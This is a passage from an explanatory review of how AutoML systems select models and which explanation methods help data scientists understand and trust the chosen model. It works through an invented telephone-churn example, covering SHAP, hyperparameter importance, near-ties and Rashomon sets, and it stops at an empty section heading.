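# What data scientists need explained about automatically chosen models

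## How automated systems choose a model and what there is to explain

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software searches for a machine-learning pipeline that performs well on a given dataset. A pipeline turns raw data into predictions through data preparation, feature engineering (constructing the input columns, or features, that a model uses) and a fitted model. AutoML grew out of two older research problems, choosing a learning algorithm and tuning its settings, which *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) combined into one. Commercial products followed. In *Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020), four graduate students tried tools from Google, Microsoft, IBM and H2O, all of which covered the work from data preparation to model evaluation without requiring any code.

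At the end of such a run, the data scientist receives a winning model and has to decide whether to use it. *XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoML from the user's side as "a black-box that creates another black-box". Both the search and the model it produces are hard to follow. An explanation can address the model or how the system arrived at it, and practitioners ask about both.

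### One run on a table of customers

For example, a telephone company might want to predict which customers are about to cancel, or "churn". Its table has one row for each of 10,000 past customers, with columns for contract type, months since joining, monthly charge, calls to the support desk, and whether the customer left. An analyst loads the table into an AutoML system, marks the last column as the one to predict, and chooses a time limit and a measure of success. Here the measure is the error rate, the share of customers the model puts in the wrong group. The system sets aside 2,000 rows as a test set and works with the other 8,000.

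The system first prepares the data. Some customers have no monthly charge on record, so the system fills the gap with a typical value. Contract type is text, so the system turns each type into a column of zeros and ones. It may also create new features, such as support calls per month of membership. Many systems search over different ways to do these steps, just as they search over models.

The system then pairs the prepared data with an algorithm. It might try logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability), a random forest (the average of many decision trees) or gradient-boosted trees (trees fitted one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it). Every algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a tree. A candidate is one complete combination of preparation steps, algorithm and settings.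 The search space is all the algorithms and settings the system may try, and it is large. Thornton and colleagues gave Auto-WEKA 39 classification algorithms, one of which, the support vector machine, had ten hyperparameters.

Each candidate has to prove itself on customers it did not learn from. In five-fold cross-validation the system cuts the 8,000 rows into five equal parts, or folds, trains the candidate on four of them and counts the errors on the fifth. It repeats this until every fold has served once for checking. The average of the five error rates is the candidate's validation score, and the list of candidates in order of that score is the leaderboard. For the invented telephone company its top might look like this, with error rates in per cent:

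| Candidate | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 13.9 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Random forest | 14.7 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| Logistic regression | 16.5 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 16.6 |

The boosted trees win by 0.2 percentage points, a difference of 16 customers out of 8,000, but do worse than the random forest in two of the five folds. Margins this small are common. Zöller and colleagues note that AutoML systems tend to create very diverse candidates "with no significant performance differences".

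Many systems take one more step and combine several good candidates into an ensemble, whose prediction is a weighted average of theirs. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and found that most did best as ensembles of several tuned configurations. Without this step, the top three models on its leaderboard would all have finished behind the fourth. The "winner" an analyst has to explain may therefore be 60 per cent boosted trees and 40 per cent random forest. When Erickson and colleagues simulated an ensemble across all their models, the models with the best individual results did not always receive the largest weights. They suspect that the procedure favours models that score better on validation data than on test data.

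After the search, the analyst runs the selected model once on the 2,000 customers in the test set. Because the search didn't use those customers' data, the result is a fairer estimate of how the model will do on new customers than the score used to select it.

### The selection problem as a formula

Thornton and colleagues wrote the task down as the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, CASH for short:

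$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ D^{(i)}_{\mathrm{train}},\ D^{(i)}_{\mathrm{valid}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of algorithms and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of permitted settings for algorithm $j$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the error that the algorithm with settings $\lambda$ makes on validation fold $i$ after training on the remaining data, and $k$ is the number of folds. The formula selects, from all the algorithms and their permitted settings, the combination with the lowest average validation error over the $k$ folds. In the churn table, $k$ is five and the right-hand column shows the average.

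Thornton and colleagues combine the choice of algorithm and the choice of its hyperparameters into one search by treating the algorithm as another hyperparameter, at the root of a tree. The other hyperparameters sit below it, and each matters only when its branch is selected. For instance, the depth of a decision tree is irrelevant if the algorithm is logistic regression.

The formula's only criterion is the loss, so anything the analyst did not build into the loss has no influence on the result. If the loss is an error rate, missing a customer who is about to leave counts the same as needlessly phoning a loyal one. The formula also has no term for whether a person can read the model, or whether a column in the table will be available on the day of the prediction. No real system evaluates every setting, so it returns the best candidate among those it had time to try. When hundreds of noisy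 averages are compared, the lowest one is probably low partly by luck.

The validation method also matters. Erickson and colleagues found that scoring models on a single held-out portion of the data, instead of by cross-validation, would have made all of them look much worse than they were and shifted the ranking in favour of models that already contain an ensemble.

### How the search picks its next candidate

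Random search tries settings at random, scores each one and keeps the best. It doesn't use earlier results to choose new settings, but it is simple and the trials can run in parallel. Erickson and colleagues used it for most of their models, scoring one default configuration and 200 random ones with eight-fold cross-validation.

Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to choose which settings to try next. After training a few candidates, the system fits a statistical model that estimates the error of untried settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then picks the candidate with the largest expected improvement. If the best error so far is 15.2 per cent, an error of 14.9 would count as an improvement of 0.3 percentage points, and an error of 16.0 as an improvement of zero. The expected improvement is the average of such values, weighted by how probable each error is. It favours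 settings that resemble good ones and settings about which little is known. The system trains the chosen candidate, refits the statistical model with the new score and repeats the process until time runs out.

SMAC, one of the two optimisers that Thornton and colleagues tested, picks every second candidate at random in case its statistical model is misleading. To save time, it compares each new candidate with the current best on one fold at a time, and it can drop a weak candidate after a single fold. A user who reads the history of such a run should therefore know that some of the low-ranked scores may rest on only one fold.

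Genetic search starts with a population of random pipelines. It scores them, discards the weak ones and makes a new generation by altering the survivors or recombining their parts. The search can change a pipeline's steps as well as its settings. Among widely used open-source systems, TPOT uses a genetic method and auto-sklearn uses Bayesian optimisation.

The reason a system tried a particular model depends on its search strategy. Random search picks candidates by chance. Bayesian optimisation usually picks candidates that look promising according to its predictions, and genetic search derives them from earlier pipelines that scored well.

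AI agents (language models that plan, write and run code over many steps) now also build pipelines by writing the code. In *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote the data preparation while the prediction model stayed fixed. All five versions ranked above every other entry on the TabArena benchmark, including the AutoML system AutoGluon.

### What a user can ask about

Drozdal and colleagues divide what an AutoML interface can show into information about the data, the process and the model. Most later studies of AutoML users adopt some version of this division.

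Data information describes the table, including how the monthly charges are distributed, how many values are missing, and what a column means. An analyst would notice from it that one column, "final bill sent", holds a date only for customers who have already cancelled. A model that uses that column will score very well in validation but be useless in practice, because the date does not exist yet when the company needs the prediction. Data scientists usually call this fault data leakage.

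Process information covers how the system built and selected its pipelines, including which features it constructed, which algorithms it tried and how it chose their settings. Commercial tools provided little of it in 2020. None of the four students in Drozdal and colleagues' pilot study understood the processes behind the tools they tried, and one said, "I have no idea what was done to the data."

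Model information describes the resulting model, including its validation score, its errors broken down by type, and explanations of its behaviour. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for instance by ranking the features by influence. A local explanation covers one prediction. For example, the SHAP method divides a customer's predicted risk among the input features. Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. A generalized additive model (GAM), for example, can be read as one curve per feature.

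Users also want to know why this candidate beat the others, and information about the model alone is not enough to explain this. Suppose the system had split the 8,000 churn rows into five folds differently. The random forest might then have led by 16 customers. But the boosted trees, refitted on all 8,000 rows with the same settings, would be exactly the same model, with the same ranking of features and the same explanation of each customer's prediction. Since that information would be the same whether the boosted trees won or lost, it cannot explain why they won.

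An explanation of why the system chose a model has to compare it with the other candidates. It would give their scores and show how much those scores varied across folds, name the metric used to choose the model, and show how much of the search space the system explored. Zöller and colleagues illustrate the last point with a fictional consultant who reviews a finished run and sees that the system tried only one pipeline with a support vector machine. One pipeline is little evidence that the algorithm performs poorly, so the consultant lets the search continue despite its low rank. Measures of hyperparameter importance, which estimate how much each setting affected the scores, also belong in such an explanation.

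When one model scores much higher than another, explanations of the models can help explain the ranking. For example, boosted trees can learn that support calls signal trouble only among new customers, a pattern that plain logistic regression misses unless someone adds a feature for it. Comparing explanations of the two models could reveal this difference, but data scientists would need an explanation of the lower-scoring model as well as the higher-scoring one.

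Model explanations are good at giving users a reason to overrule the leaderboard. *XAutoML* describes another invented user, a physician who wants to predict the risk of heart disease and receives a model with 87 per cent validation accuracy. The other candidates score about the same. The physician finds that the top model uses the patient's sex as its second most important feature, disagrees with this, and moves on to the runner-up, which relies on chest pain during exercise. The feature ranking gave the physician grounds for rejecting the top model but did not explain why it had ranked first.

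### Who is asking

Expert data scientists can read code, know the algorithms and could have built the model themselves. They use AutoML to save time or to get a first model to improve on, and they often have to justify the result to a client or a manager. "Citizen" data scientists, a label from the software industry, build models alongside another job, such as marketing analysis, usually with tools that need no code. Writing about such non-experts, Thornton and colleagues observed that many users pick an algorithm for its reputation or intuitive appeal, or leave every setting at its default.

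Domain experts, such as the physician in the example above or the head of customer service at the telephone company, know the subject of the data. They can tell whether a pattern makes sense even if they don't know what a random forest is. Operations engineers deploy the finished pipeline and keep it running. They care about which columns it needs, how it fails and what it costs to run, and they may not think an ensemble is worth using for a gain of a fraction of a percentage point.

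The labels "domain expert", "data scientist" and "AutoML researcher" are imprecise. Zöller and colleagues recruited 36 people from these groups, and many said that no single role fitted them. The team proposes describing users instead by their knowledge of the subject, of machine learning and of AutoML itself. They found that 55 per cent of the participants were proficient in at least two of these areas. A study that reports what "data scientists" want may therefore average over people with rather different needs.

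### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research on explaining AutoML studies whether an explanation makes people trust the system more. A system can be transparent without being understandable. Drozdal and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the quality of an interface that lets a user grasp what a system is for, how well it performs, what it will do next and how it reasons. Understandability is how comprehensible the system is to the person using it. A complete record of 400 candidates and their settings is transparent, for example, but most people would understand very little of it.

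The standard reference on trust is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust therefore differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. A data scientist with a deadline may deploy a model without trusting it, or may trust a model but lack the time to set it up.

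Studies of AutoML often blur the distinction between trust and reliance. Drozdal and colleagues define trust as confidence in a system's output together with willingness to act on it, and they measure it as willingness to deploy a model. In Lee and See's scheme, that willingness is an intention, a stage between the attitude of trust and the behaviour of reliance. In this literature, "trust" usually means an answer on a questionnaire, and "reliance" means what the person then does with the model.

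Lee and See's central idea is that a person's trust should match what the system can do, a match they call calibration. Their first recommendation to designers is to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Trust that exceeds the system's capability leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or situation. An analyst whose trust is highly specific might trust the churn model for private customers but doubt it for the few business customers in the table.

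The same idea applies to behaviour. Reliance is calibrated when people use sound output and reject flawed output. Over-reliance is accepting output that they should have rejected.

Trust can rise while calibration falls, as a made-up trial illustrates. Ten data scientists each review two churn models, one sound and one with the leaked "final bill sent" column. With a plain interface, they rate their trust in the sound model at 4 out of 7 and in the leaky one at 3. Six would deploy the sound model and three the leaky one, which makes 13 correct decisions out of 20. The designers then add attractive charts of the search. Trust rises to 6 for both models, and nine people would deploy each. Average trust has risen by two and a half points, but the data scientists no longer distinguish the sound model from the leaky one, and correct decisions have fallen to 10 out of 20. The charts would look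 like a success in a study that used only the trust questionnaire, or in one that tested only sound models, because the number of people who would deploy the sound model rose from six to nine.

Researchers have found similar effects outside data science. Lee and See cite experiments in which more realistic images increased people's trust in an aid for spotting targets and their reliance on it. In another experiment they cite, pilots became more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to support trust in autonomous systems, describes a study in which feedback on performance raised people's reported trust without a matching change in their behaviour towards the system. None of these studies involved AutoML, but a polished leaderboard could plausibly have the same effect as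 a detailed picture.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibration, the match between trust and trustworthiness, can't be measured without a known correct answer. They accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to it where goals, options or outcomes are uncertain. The churn case contains both kinds of problem. Whether a column leaks is a matter of fact, so an experimenter can plant a leak and count who notices. Whether the company should act on the model is harder to settle, because it depends on what a lost customer is worth and whether a phone call would change anyone's mind, and the calls themselves would affect who leaves.

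## Methods that compute explanations of a model and of its selection

Most explanation methods describe how one trained model turns inputs into predictions. A smaller group uses the record of a model search to estimate which choices raised the score. AutoML users encounter both kinds, sometimes under the same name. For instance, Shapley values can divide one customer's predicted risk among the model's inputs, or the accuracy gained by tuning among the hyperparameters.

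### Explanations of a finished model

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model does when one column stops carrying information. For the churn model, the analyst shuffles the contract types among the 2,000 test customers, leaves the other columns unchanged and scores the model again. If the error rate rises from 15 to 19 per cent, contract type has an importance of four percentage points. The method works for any model, and it would rank the leaked "final bill sent" column first, where an attentive analyst could spot it.

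Shuffling a column to measure its importance misleads when columns contain overlapping information. Suppose the table also records the total each customer has paid so far, which is roughly the monthly charge times the months since joining. If the analyst shuffles the total, the model can still get most of the same information from the other two columns, so the total looks unimportant. The other two may look unimportant too, even though the model would do much worse if all three were removed. Shuffling also produces customers who can't exist, such as someone who joined last month and has paid five years of bills. The training data contained no such customers, so the analyst can learn little from the model's errors on them.

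Partial dependence shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect. To draw the curve for monthly charge, the analyst sets every customer's charge to 20, averages the model's predictions, sets every charge to 30, averages again, and so on along the axis. For feature $j$ at value $x$ the curve is

$$\hat{f}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{f}\left(x,\ \mathbf{x}_{i,-j}\right)$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the model, $n$ is the number of rows, and $\mathbf{x}_{i,-j}$ is row $i$ without feature $j$.

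An average can hide opposite effects. If a higher charge raises the risk by 20 percentage points for half the customers and lowers it by 20 for the other half, the average curve is flat and the charge seems not to matter. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing one curve per customer. Overlapping columns also make the average curve less reliable, because the method pairs every charge with every customer, even when the combination is implausible. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) recommends accumulated local effects as an improvement, a method that adds up the effects of small changes near the values customers actually have.

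A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. The analyst replaces the true outcomes in the table with the complex model's predictions and fits, say, a decision tree with eight leaves. LIME, a widely used method, fits a surrogate around a single customer. It makes slightly altered copies of the customer's record, collects the complex model's predictions for them, and fits a weighted sum of the record's values to those predictions.

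A surrogate is only useful where it agrees with the model, and an overall agreement rate can overstate how useful it is. Suppose the churn model flags 300 of the 2,000 test customers as likely to leave, and the tree agrees with the model on 92 per cent of all customers. That leaves 160 disagreements, which could all fall among the 300 flagged customers. The tree would then disagree with the model on more than half of the people the company plans to phone. Even a tree that matched every prediction might use different columns from the model.

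SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which shares out the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the features, and the credit for feature $i$ in one prediction is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The value $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ take this customer's values and the rest take values from a reference group, such as all customers. The bracketed term is the change in prediction from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction weights the changes so that $\phi_i$ is their average over every order in which the features could be added.

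The credits SHAP assigns to the features always add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average. If the average predicted risk is 20 per cent and a customer's is 55 per cent, SHAP might assign 20 percentage points to support calls, 18 to contract type, and minus 3 to monthly charge.

These figures depend on the reference group. If the same customer were compared with others who also make many support calls, SHAP would give the calls almost no credit. SHAP also splits joint effects between features. Suppose the model adds 30 points of risk only for customers who are both new and frequent callers. If the reference customers are neither, SHAP gives each feature 15 points, and a reader could easily conclude that frequent calls alone add 15 points, when they add nothing on their own. The figures also describe the model, so the company can't use them to determine whether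 answering calls faster would keep anyone from leaving.

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, a generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

An analyst can plot each $f_j$ as a curve, and these curves and the constant $\beta_0$ make up the whole model. On the scale of the formula, a feature's partial dependence curve has the same shape as its $f_j$, so averaging loses no information.

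The basic form of a GAM has no term for a joint effect, so it can't represent the rule about new customers who call often unless someone adds a term for that pair. When columns carry overlapping information, one curve can rise while another falls to compensate, and neither makes sense alone. The vertical axis shows log-odds, which few people read easily. In user studies, data scientists have misread both GAM and SHAP plots.

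### Which settings raised the score

The record of a search is a table with one row per candidate and columns for its hyperparameters and validation score. Interfaces that chart this record leave users to find patterns by eye. The methods below estimate these patterns, usually by first fitting a regression model that predicts the score of any combination of settings, including ones the system never tried.

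Consider boosted trees with two hyperparameters, depth and learning rate (how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones). The search has found better values than the defaults for both. The accuracies are:

| | Default depth | Tuned depth |
|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Tuned learning rate | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Partial dependence works on hyperparameters just as it does on features. Averaged over the two depths, accuracy rises from 0.81 with the default learning rate to 0.865 with the tuned one. Averaged over the two learning rates, it rises from 0.825 with the default depth to 0.85 with the tuned one. In a real search, parts of the curve are less certain than they look, because Bayesian optimisation trains many candidates in promising regions and few elsewhere. Some researchers therefore draw the curves with uncertainty bands.

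Functional ANOVA, which Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown applied to hyperparameters in 2014, measures how much of the variation in scores each hyperparameter accounts for. The four accuracies average 0.8375, with a variance of 0.00091875. The learning rate moves the average up or down by 0.0275. The square of this is 0.00075625, which is 82 per cent of the variance. Depth moves the average by 0.0125 and accounts for 17 per cent. The remaining 0.7 per cent comes from the interaction, because tuning both settings improves accuracy by slightly more than the sum of the gains from tuning each alone.

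Shapley values divide the gain itself, here the increase of 0.08 from 0.80 to 0.88, between the learning rate and depth. The learning rate adds 0.05 if it changes first and 0.06 if it changes after depth, so its credit is the average, 0.055. Depth adds 0.02 if it changes first and 0.03 if it changes second, so its credit is 0.025. The two credits add up to 0.08.

Both methods rank the learning rate first, but it accounts for 82 per cent of the variance and only 69 per cent of the gain. The shares differ because variance squares the effects, which exaggerates the larger one. An interface that displays "importance: 82%" without naming the quantity may lead a user to think that depth hardly matters, although tuning it added two to three percentage points of accuracy.

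In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) developed the Shapley approach into a set of measures. The calculation above corresponds to their ablation measure, which compares a finished configuration with a default. A second measure, tunability, is the best score a system could reach by tuning a given group of hyperparameters and leaving the rest at their defaults. They contrast tunability with sensitivity, the variance that functional ANOVA decomposes.

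An artificial example in the paper shows how tunability and sensitivity differ. Two hyperparameters each add one point to the score when set correctly, but the first has two possible values and the second has more. Both have a tunability of 1. If the second has ten values, their sensitivities are 0.25 and 0.09, because a random guess among ten values is wrong 90% of the time and the score therefore varies less. If the default settings are already the best ones, both tunability values fall to zero because tuning can't improve the score, while the sensitivity values stay the same.

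A search can also tune one hyperparameter when tuning another could have helped about as much. Wever and colleagues took a tuned configuration of a language model from a standard benchmark. In the ablation, most of its improvement came from the initial learning rate. In the tunability analysis, the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum had equal weight, with a negative interaction between them. This suggests that tuning the momentum could have brought a similar gain, but the search happened to tune the learning rate. A user who saw only the ablation result might wrongly infer that momentum is irrelevant to this problem.

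To check that the credits are useful, they picked the two most important hyperparameters according to each method and ran new searches over just those two. The searches based on HyperSHAP scored clearly better than those based on functional ANOVA, and tunability did better than sensitivity. They also built an optimiser that could not tune weight decay, a setting that limits the size of a model's weights, and HyperSHAP detected the omission. When they examined SMAC's internal model during a run of about 6,000 evaluations, it had identified the most important hyperparameters early but needed far more evaluations to learn how they interact. An explanation requested halfway through a run may therefore identify the important settings well but describe their combined effects poorly.

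These tests were run on computers, and none involved a data scientist trying to understand a result. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because in principle every group of hyperparameters needs its own search. In practice, a regression model fitted to earlier scores replaces most of the searches, so its errors carry over to the credits. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) also uses such a model, and proposes using the credits before a search as well as after it, to decide which settings are worth tuning.

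The larger limitation for an AutoML user is that HyperSHAP explains only why one configuration of an algorithm beats another configuration of the same algorithm. Wever and colleagues leave the choice between algorithms or whole pipelines to future work. On the churn leaderboard, HyperSHAP could explain why the boosted trees do better than they would with default settings, but not why they beat the random forest.

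### Near-ties and lucky winners

It is worth checking whether one candidate really beat another before explaining why. If two candidates classify the same 2,000 test cases with accuracies of 87.4 and 87.1 per cent, they differ by only six correct answers (1,748 against 1,742).

Most of the cases say nothing about which model is better, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. The evidence lies in the cases where exactly one is right. Say there are 66 that only the leader gets right and 60 that only the runner-up gets right. If the models were equally accurate, each of these 126 cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, one of several that Paterakis and colleagues list for comparing models, divides the difference by its expected spread:

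$$z = \frac{66 - 60}{\sqrt{66 + 60}} = \frac{6}{11.22} \approx 0.53$$

Two equally accurate models would produce a gap at least this large about six times in ten, so the ranking of these two candidates is close to arbitrary. To reach the conventional threshold of about 1.96, the leader would need to win about 74 of the 126 cases, a lead of 1.1 percentage points.

The data are compatible with anything from a 0.8-point deficit to a 1.4-point lead, so the test doesn't prove that the models are equal. The test also treats both models as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that would come from retraining them on other data. An analyst who compares the leader with twenty rivals also needs a stricter threshold, because some differences will look significant by chance. But for this pair, luck mostly explains the win, and the analyst can reasonably choose between the models on other grounds, such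 as speed or readability.

Luck also inflates the winner's score. Suppose a system tries 100 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 87.0 per cent, and any two of them disagree about as often as the pair above. The part of the noise that differs between candidates then has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. The highest of 100 random draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 88.0 per cent, one point above its true accuracy, even with no mistake in the code or leak in the data.

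Paterakis and colleagues warn about the same bias in cross-validation and point to several statistical corrections. A single run on an untouched test set avoids the bias. However, if an interface displays one "accuracy" and does not show whether it comes from the leaderboard or from such a run, users cannot judge that figure.

### Many good models with different explanations

The two candidates with nearly equal accuracy disagree on 126 of 2,000 customers (6.3 per cent), so a customer may get a retention offer under one model but not the other. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are about as accurate as the best one.

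Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, define it for an AutoML run as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\varepsilon} = \{M_k \in \mathcal{M} : \phi(M_k) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\phi(M^{*})\}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of trained models, $\phi$ is the error, $M^{*}$ is the model with the lowest error and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. They use 5 per cent. In the churn example the best error rate is 15.0 per cent, so the limit is 15.75. The random forest, at 15.2, belongs to the set and the logistic regression, at 16.6, does not.

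The Rashomon partial dependence profile averages the partial dependence curves of all the models in a set of about the same quality. To show how stable the average is, the method repeatedly samples models from the set with replacement, averages the curves in each sample and plots the range of these averages as a band around the main curve. The coverage rate is the share of points at which the best model's own curve lies inside the band. Low coverage is a warning that the best model's explanation is unusual for the set.

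Cavus and colleagues ran H2O's AutoML system on 35 regression datasets, with a limit of about 20 models and six minutes per dataset. On six datasets, only the best model met the tolerance, so there were no others to compare it with. The coverage rate was below 70 per cent on 15 of the other 29. Coverage also tended to be lower where a larger share of the models met the tolerance (a rank correlation of −0.53).

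On a dataset about forest fires, 21 of 22 models were within 5 per cent of the best. The best model's curve for temperature sloped slightly downwards, while the average curve for the whole set rose clearly, and only 30 per cent of the best model's curve lay inside the band. An analyst who looked only at the best model would report that heat has little effect on how much forest burns, or even reduces it. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the band covered 90 per cent of the best model's curve for surface area, so the analyst could be more confident that the curve's shape did not depend on which model was chosen.

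Part of the correlation between large sets and low coverage probably comes from the measure itself, however. The band describes uncertainty about the average curve. It is narrower than the spread of the individual curves and tends to shrink as the set grows. With only two models in the set, a quarter of the random samples contain the best model twice, so a typical 95 per cent band extends to that model's curve and coverage is almost guaranteed to be complete. Four of the datasets with two models in the set have a coverage of exactly 100 per cent. Plotting the individual curves would show disagreement more directly.

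Most of the models in these runs were also ensembles of trees, and a set with more varied algorithms might disagree more. Cavus and colleagues did not test the plots on people, but name user studies as a next step. It remains unknown whether seeing the band makes data scientists more careful about the winning model or just makes the chart harder for them to read.

### Recommendations based on a dataset's characteristics

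Some AutoML systems use results from many earlier datasets to guide each new search, an approach called meta-learning. They describe the new dataset with a few dozen numbers, such as its number of columns, how skewed they are and how well a quick, simple algorithm does on it. A second model, trained on the earlier results, uses these numbers to predict which pipelines will work. Explaining a recommendation from such a system therefore requires a different kind of answer, based on how similar pipelines performed on other people's data.

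Camilo da Silva, Lorena and colleagues (2026) applied explanation methods to this second model in *Explaining AutoClustering*. They studied clustering, in which a system sorts rows into groups without a known correct answer. They reviewed 22 systems and examined the four that used a suitable kind of model and that they could reconstruct: AutoClust, AutoCluster, ML2DAC and PoAC.

For an overall picture, they extracted rules of the form "this characteristic is above that threshold" from each model and ranked the rules by how central they were to the model's decisions. For individual recommendations, they used SHAP with the dataset's characteristics as features. In all four systems, a few characteristics drove most decisions, mainly simple statistics and quick trial clusterings. Measures of dataset complexity, which take a lot of computation, never appeared among the top rules of the two systems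 that include them.

SHAP also showed that PoAC's predictions depended heavily on two scores that reward compact, well-separated groups. That preference is a sensible default, but a retailer whose customers form long, winding or overlapping groups could get a recommendation based on a definition of a good cluster that doesn't fit its data. Nobody had written the preference down as a rule, and users would have little chance of noticing it without an explanation of the recommending model.

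Camilo da Silva and colleagues then used the rankings to simplify PoAC:

| Characteristics used | Time to compute them for 6,000 datasets | Variation in clustering quality explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 39 (original) | 4 h 54 min | 0.86 |
| 24 | 4 h 49 min | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7 min | 0.83 |

Most of the computing time had gone into characteristics that added little. Dropping them saves about three seconds per dataset, which matters more to a company that runs the system at scale than to an analyst with one table. For the analyst, the shorter list may be more useful as an explanation, because a person can check ten characteristics but is unlikely to check 39.

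The evidence comes from clustering and, for the simplified versions, from artificial data. Systems that predict a known outcome, as in the churn example, also use meta-learning, but their recommending models may rely on different characteristics. An explanation of why a system recommended boosted trees also doesn't show whether they will work well on this table.

### Searching only for models that people can read

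An analyst can avoid having to explain a complex model by restricting the search to interpretable ones. In the selection formula, this means shortening the list of algorithms $\mathcal{A}$ to, for example, GAMs, small decision trees and logistic regression. The selected model is then its own explanation, so the analyst doesn't need to check whether a surrogate imitates it well or whether SHAP used a suitable reference group.

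The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Paterakis and colleagues write that black-box models often outperform them, and that this is why most research on explanation deals with black boxes. On the churn table, logistic regression has an error rate 1.6 percentage points higher than the boosted trees, which amounts to 128 more errors among 8,000 customers. Whether that is too many depends on what an error costs and on how much the company needs to justify its decisions.

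The gap varies between datasets, so it makes sense to measure it by running both searches and comparing their winners. If the Rashomon set contains a readable model, choosing it loses almost no accuracy. If the best readable model is much less accurate, the company at least knows how much accuracy it would lose by choosing it. Restricting the search from the start saves computing time but leaves that loss unknown.

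A pipeline can be hard to interpret even when its model is readable. The churn system fills in missing monthly charges with a typical value, say 40. If customers with no charge on record leave more often than others, perhaps because their accounts are in dispute, a GAM fitted to the prepared table may have a sharp peak at 40 in its curve for monthly charge. The curve shows the model accurately, but an analyst who doesn't know about the preparation step would wrongly conclude from it that a charge of 40 drives customers away.

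Automatic feature engineering makes this worse. If the system replaces the original columns with weighted mixtures of them all, a GAM has one curve per mixture, and no one at the telephone company can say what a mixture means. The result would stay readable only if the search restricted the preparation steps as well as the models, and the interface showed what each step did to the data. Of the 23 explanation and AutoML tools that Paterakis and colleagues rated, only the commercial product DataRobot displays the output of each preparation step.

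Restricting the search to GAMs also doesn't explain why the search chose one model over the others. A search over 200 GAMs can end in a near-tie just as easily as a search over 200 boosted ensembles, and the nearly tied GAMs may have different curves.

### Questions without a tested method

Paterakis and colleagues collected 112 questions that users might ask at different stages of a machine-learning project. For each question, they name the likely users and a method that could answer it, and record which of the 23 tools provide an answer. They drew on earlier research and their own experience but have not tested the catalogue with users. Some of the researchers work for JADBio, the company behind one of the tools. The catalogue is useful for finding out what software offers, but it can't be used to judge how often people ask each question.

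Questions about the finished model have the best coverage. Nearly all the tools can list its most influential features, and many can show how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. The search is covered much less. Researchers have studied hyperparameter importance for more than a decade, yet none of the 23 tools shows which hyperparameters mattered most or how a given one affected the score. None reports whether the important features stay the same across different good models, which is the question the Rashomon profile addresses. Methods exist in these cases, but software that includes them is missing, as is evidence that people understand the results.

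Other questions have no established method. For 27 of the 112 questions, the catalogue lists an "AI explanation", a text that a language model would write by combining the output of other methods. These include practical questions, such as whether the chosen metric is appropriate, whether the search space needs changing, whether the system left out an important hyperparameter and whether the table needs more columns. Paterakis and colleagues describe how an assistant might write these explanations, but they did not build one, so there is no evidence yet that its answers would be correct. Whether the metric fits the company's goals is even harder to answer because it depends on facts that are not in the data, and none of the tools addresses it.

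The catalogue's list of data questions omits the question of whether every column will be available when the model makes its prediction. Paterakis and colleagues do discuss leakage and suggest looking for columns that correlate strongly with the outcome, though they note that some strong correlations are legitimate. A correlation can flag the column "final bill sent" as suspicious, but someone has to know when the company fills it in to confirm the leak.

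## Interviews on why practitioners ask for explanations

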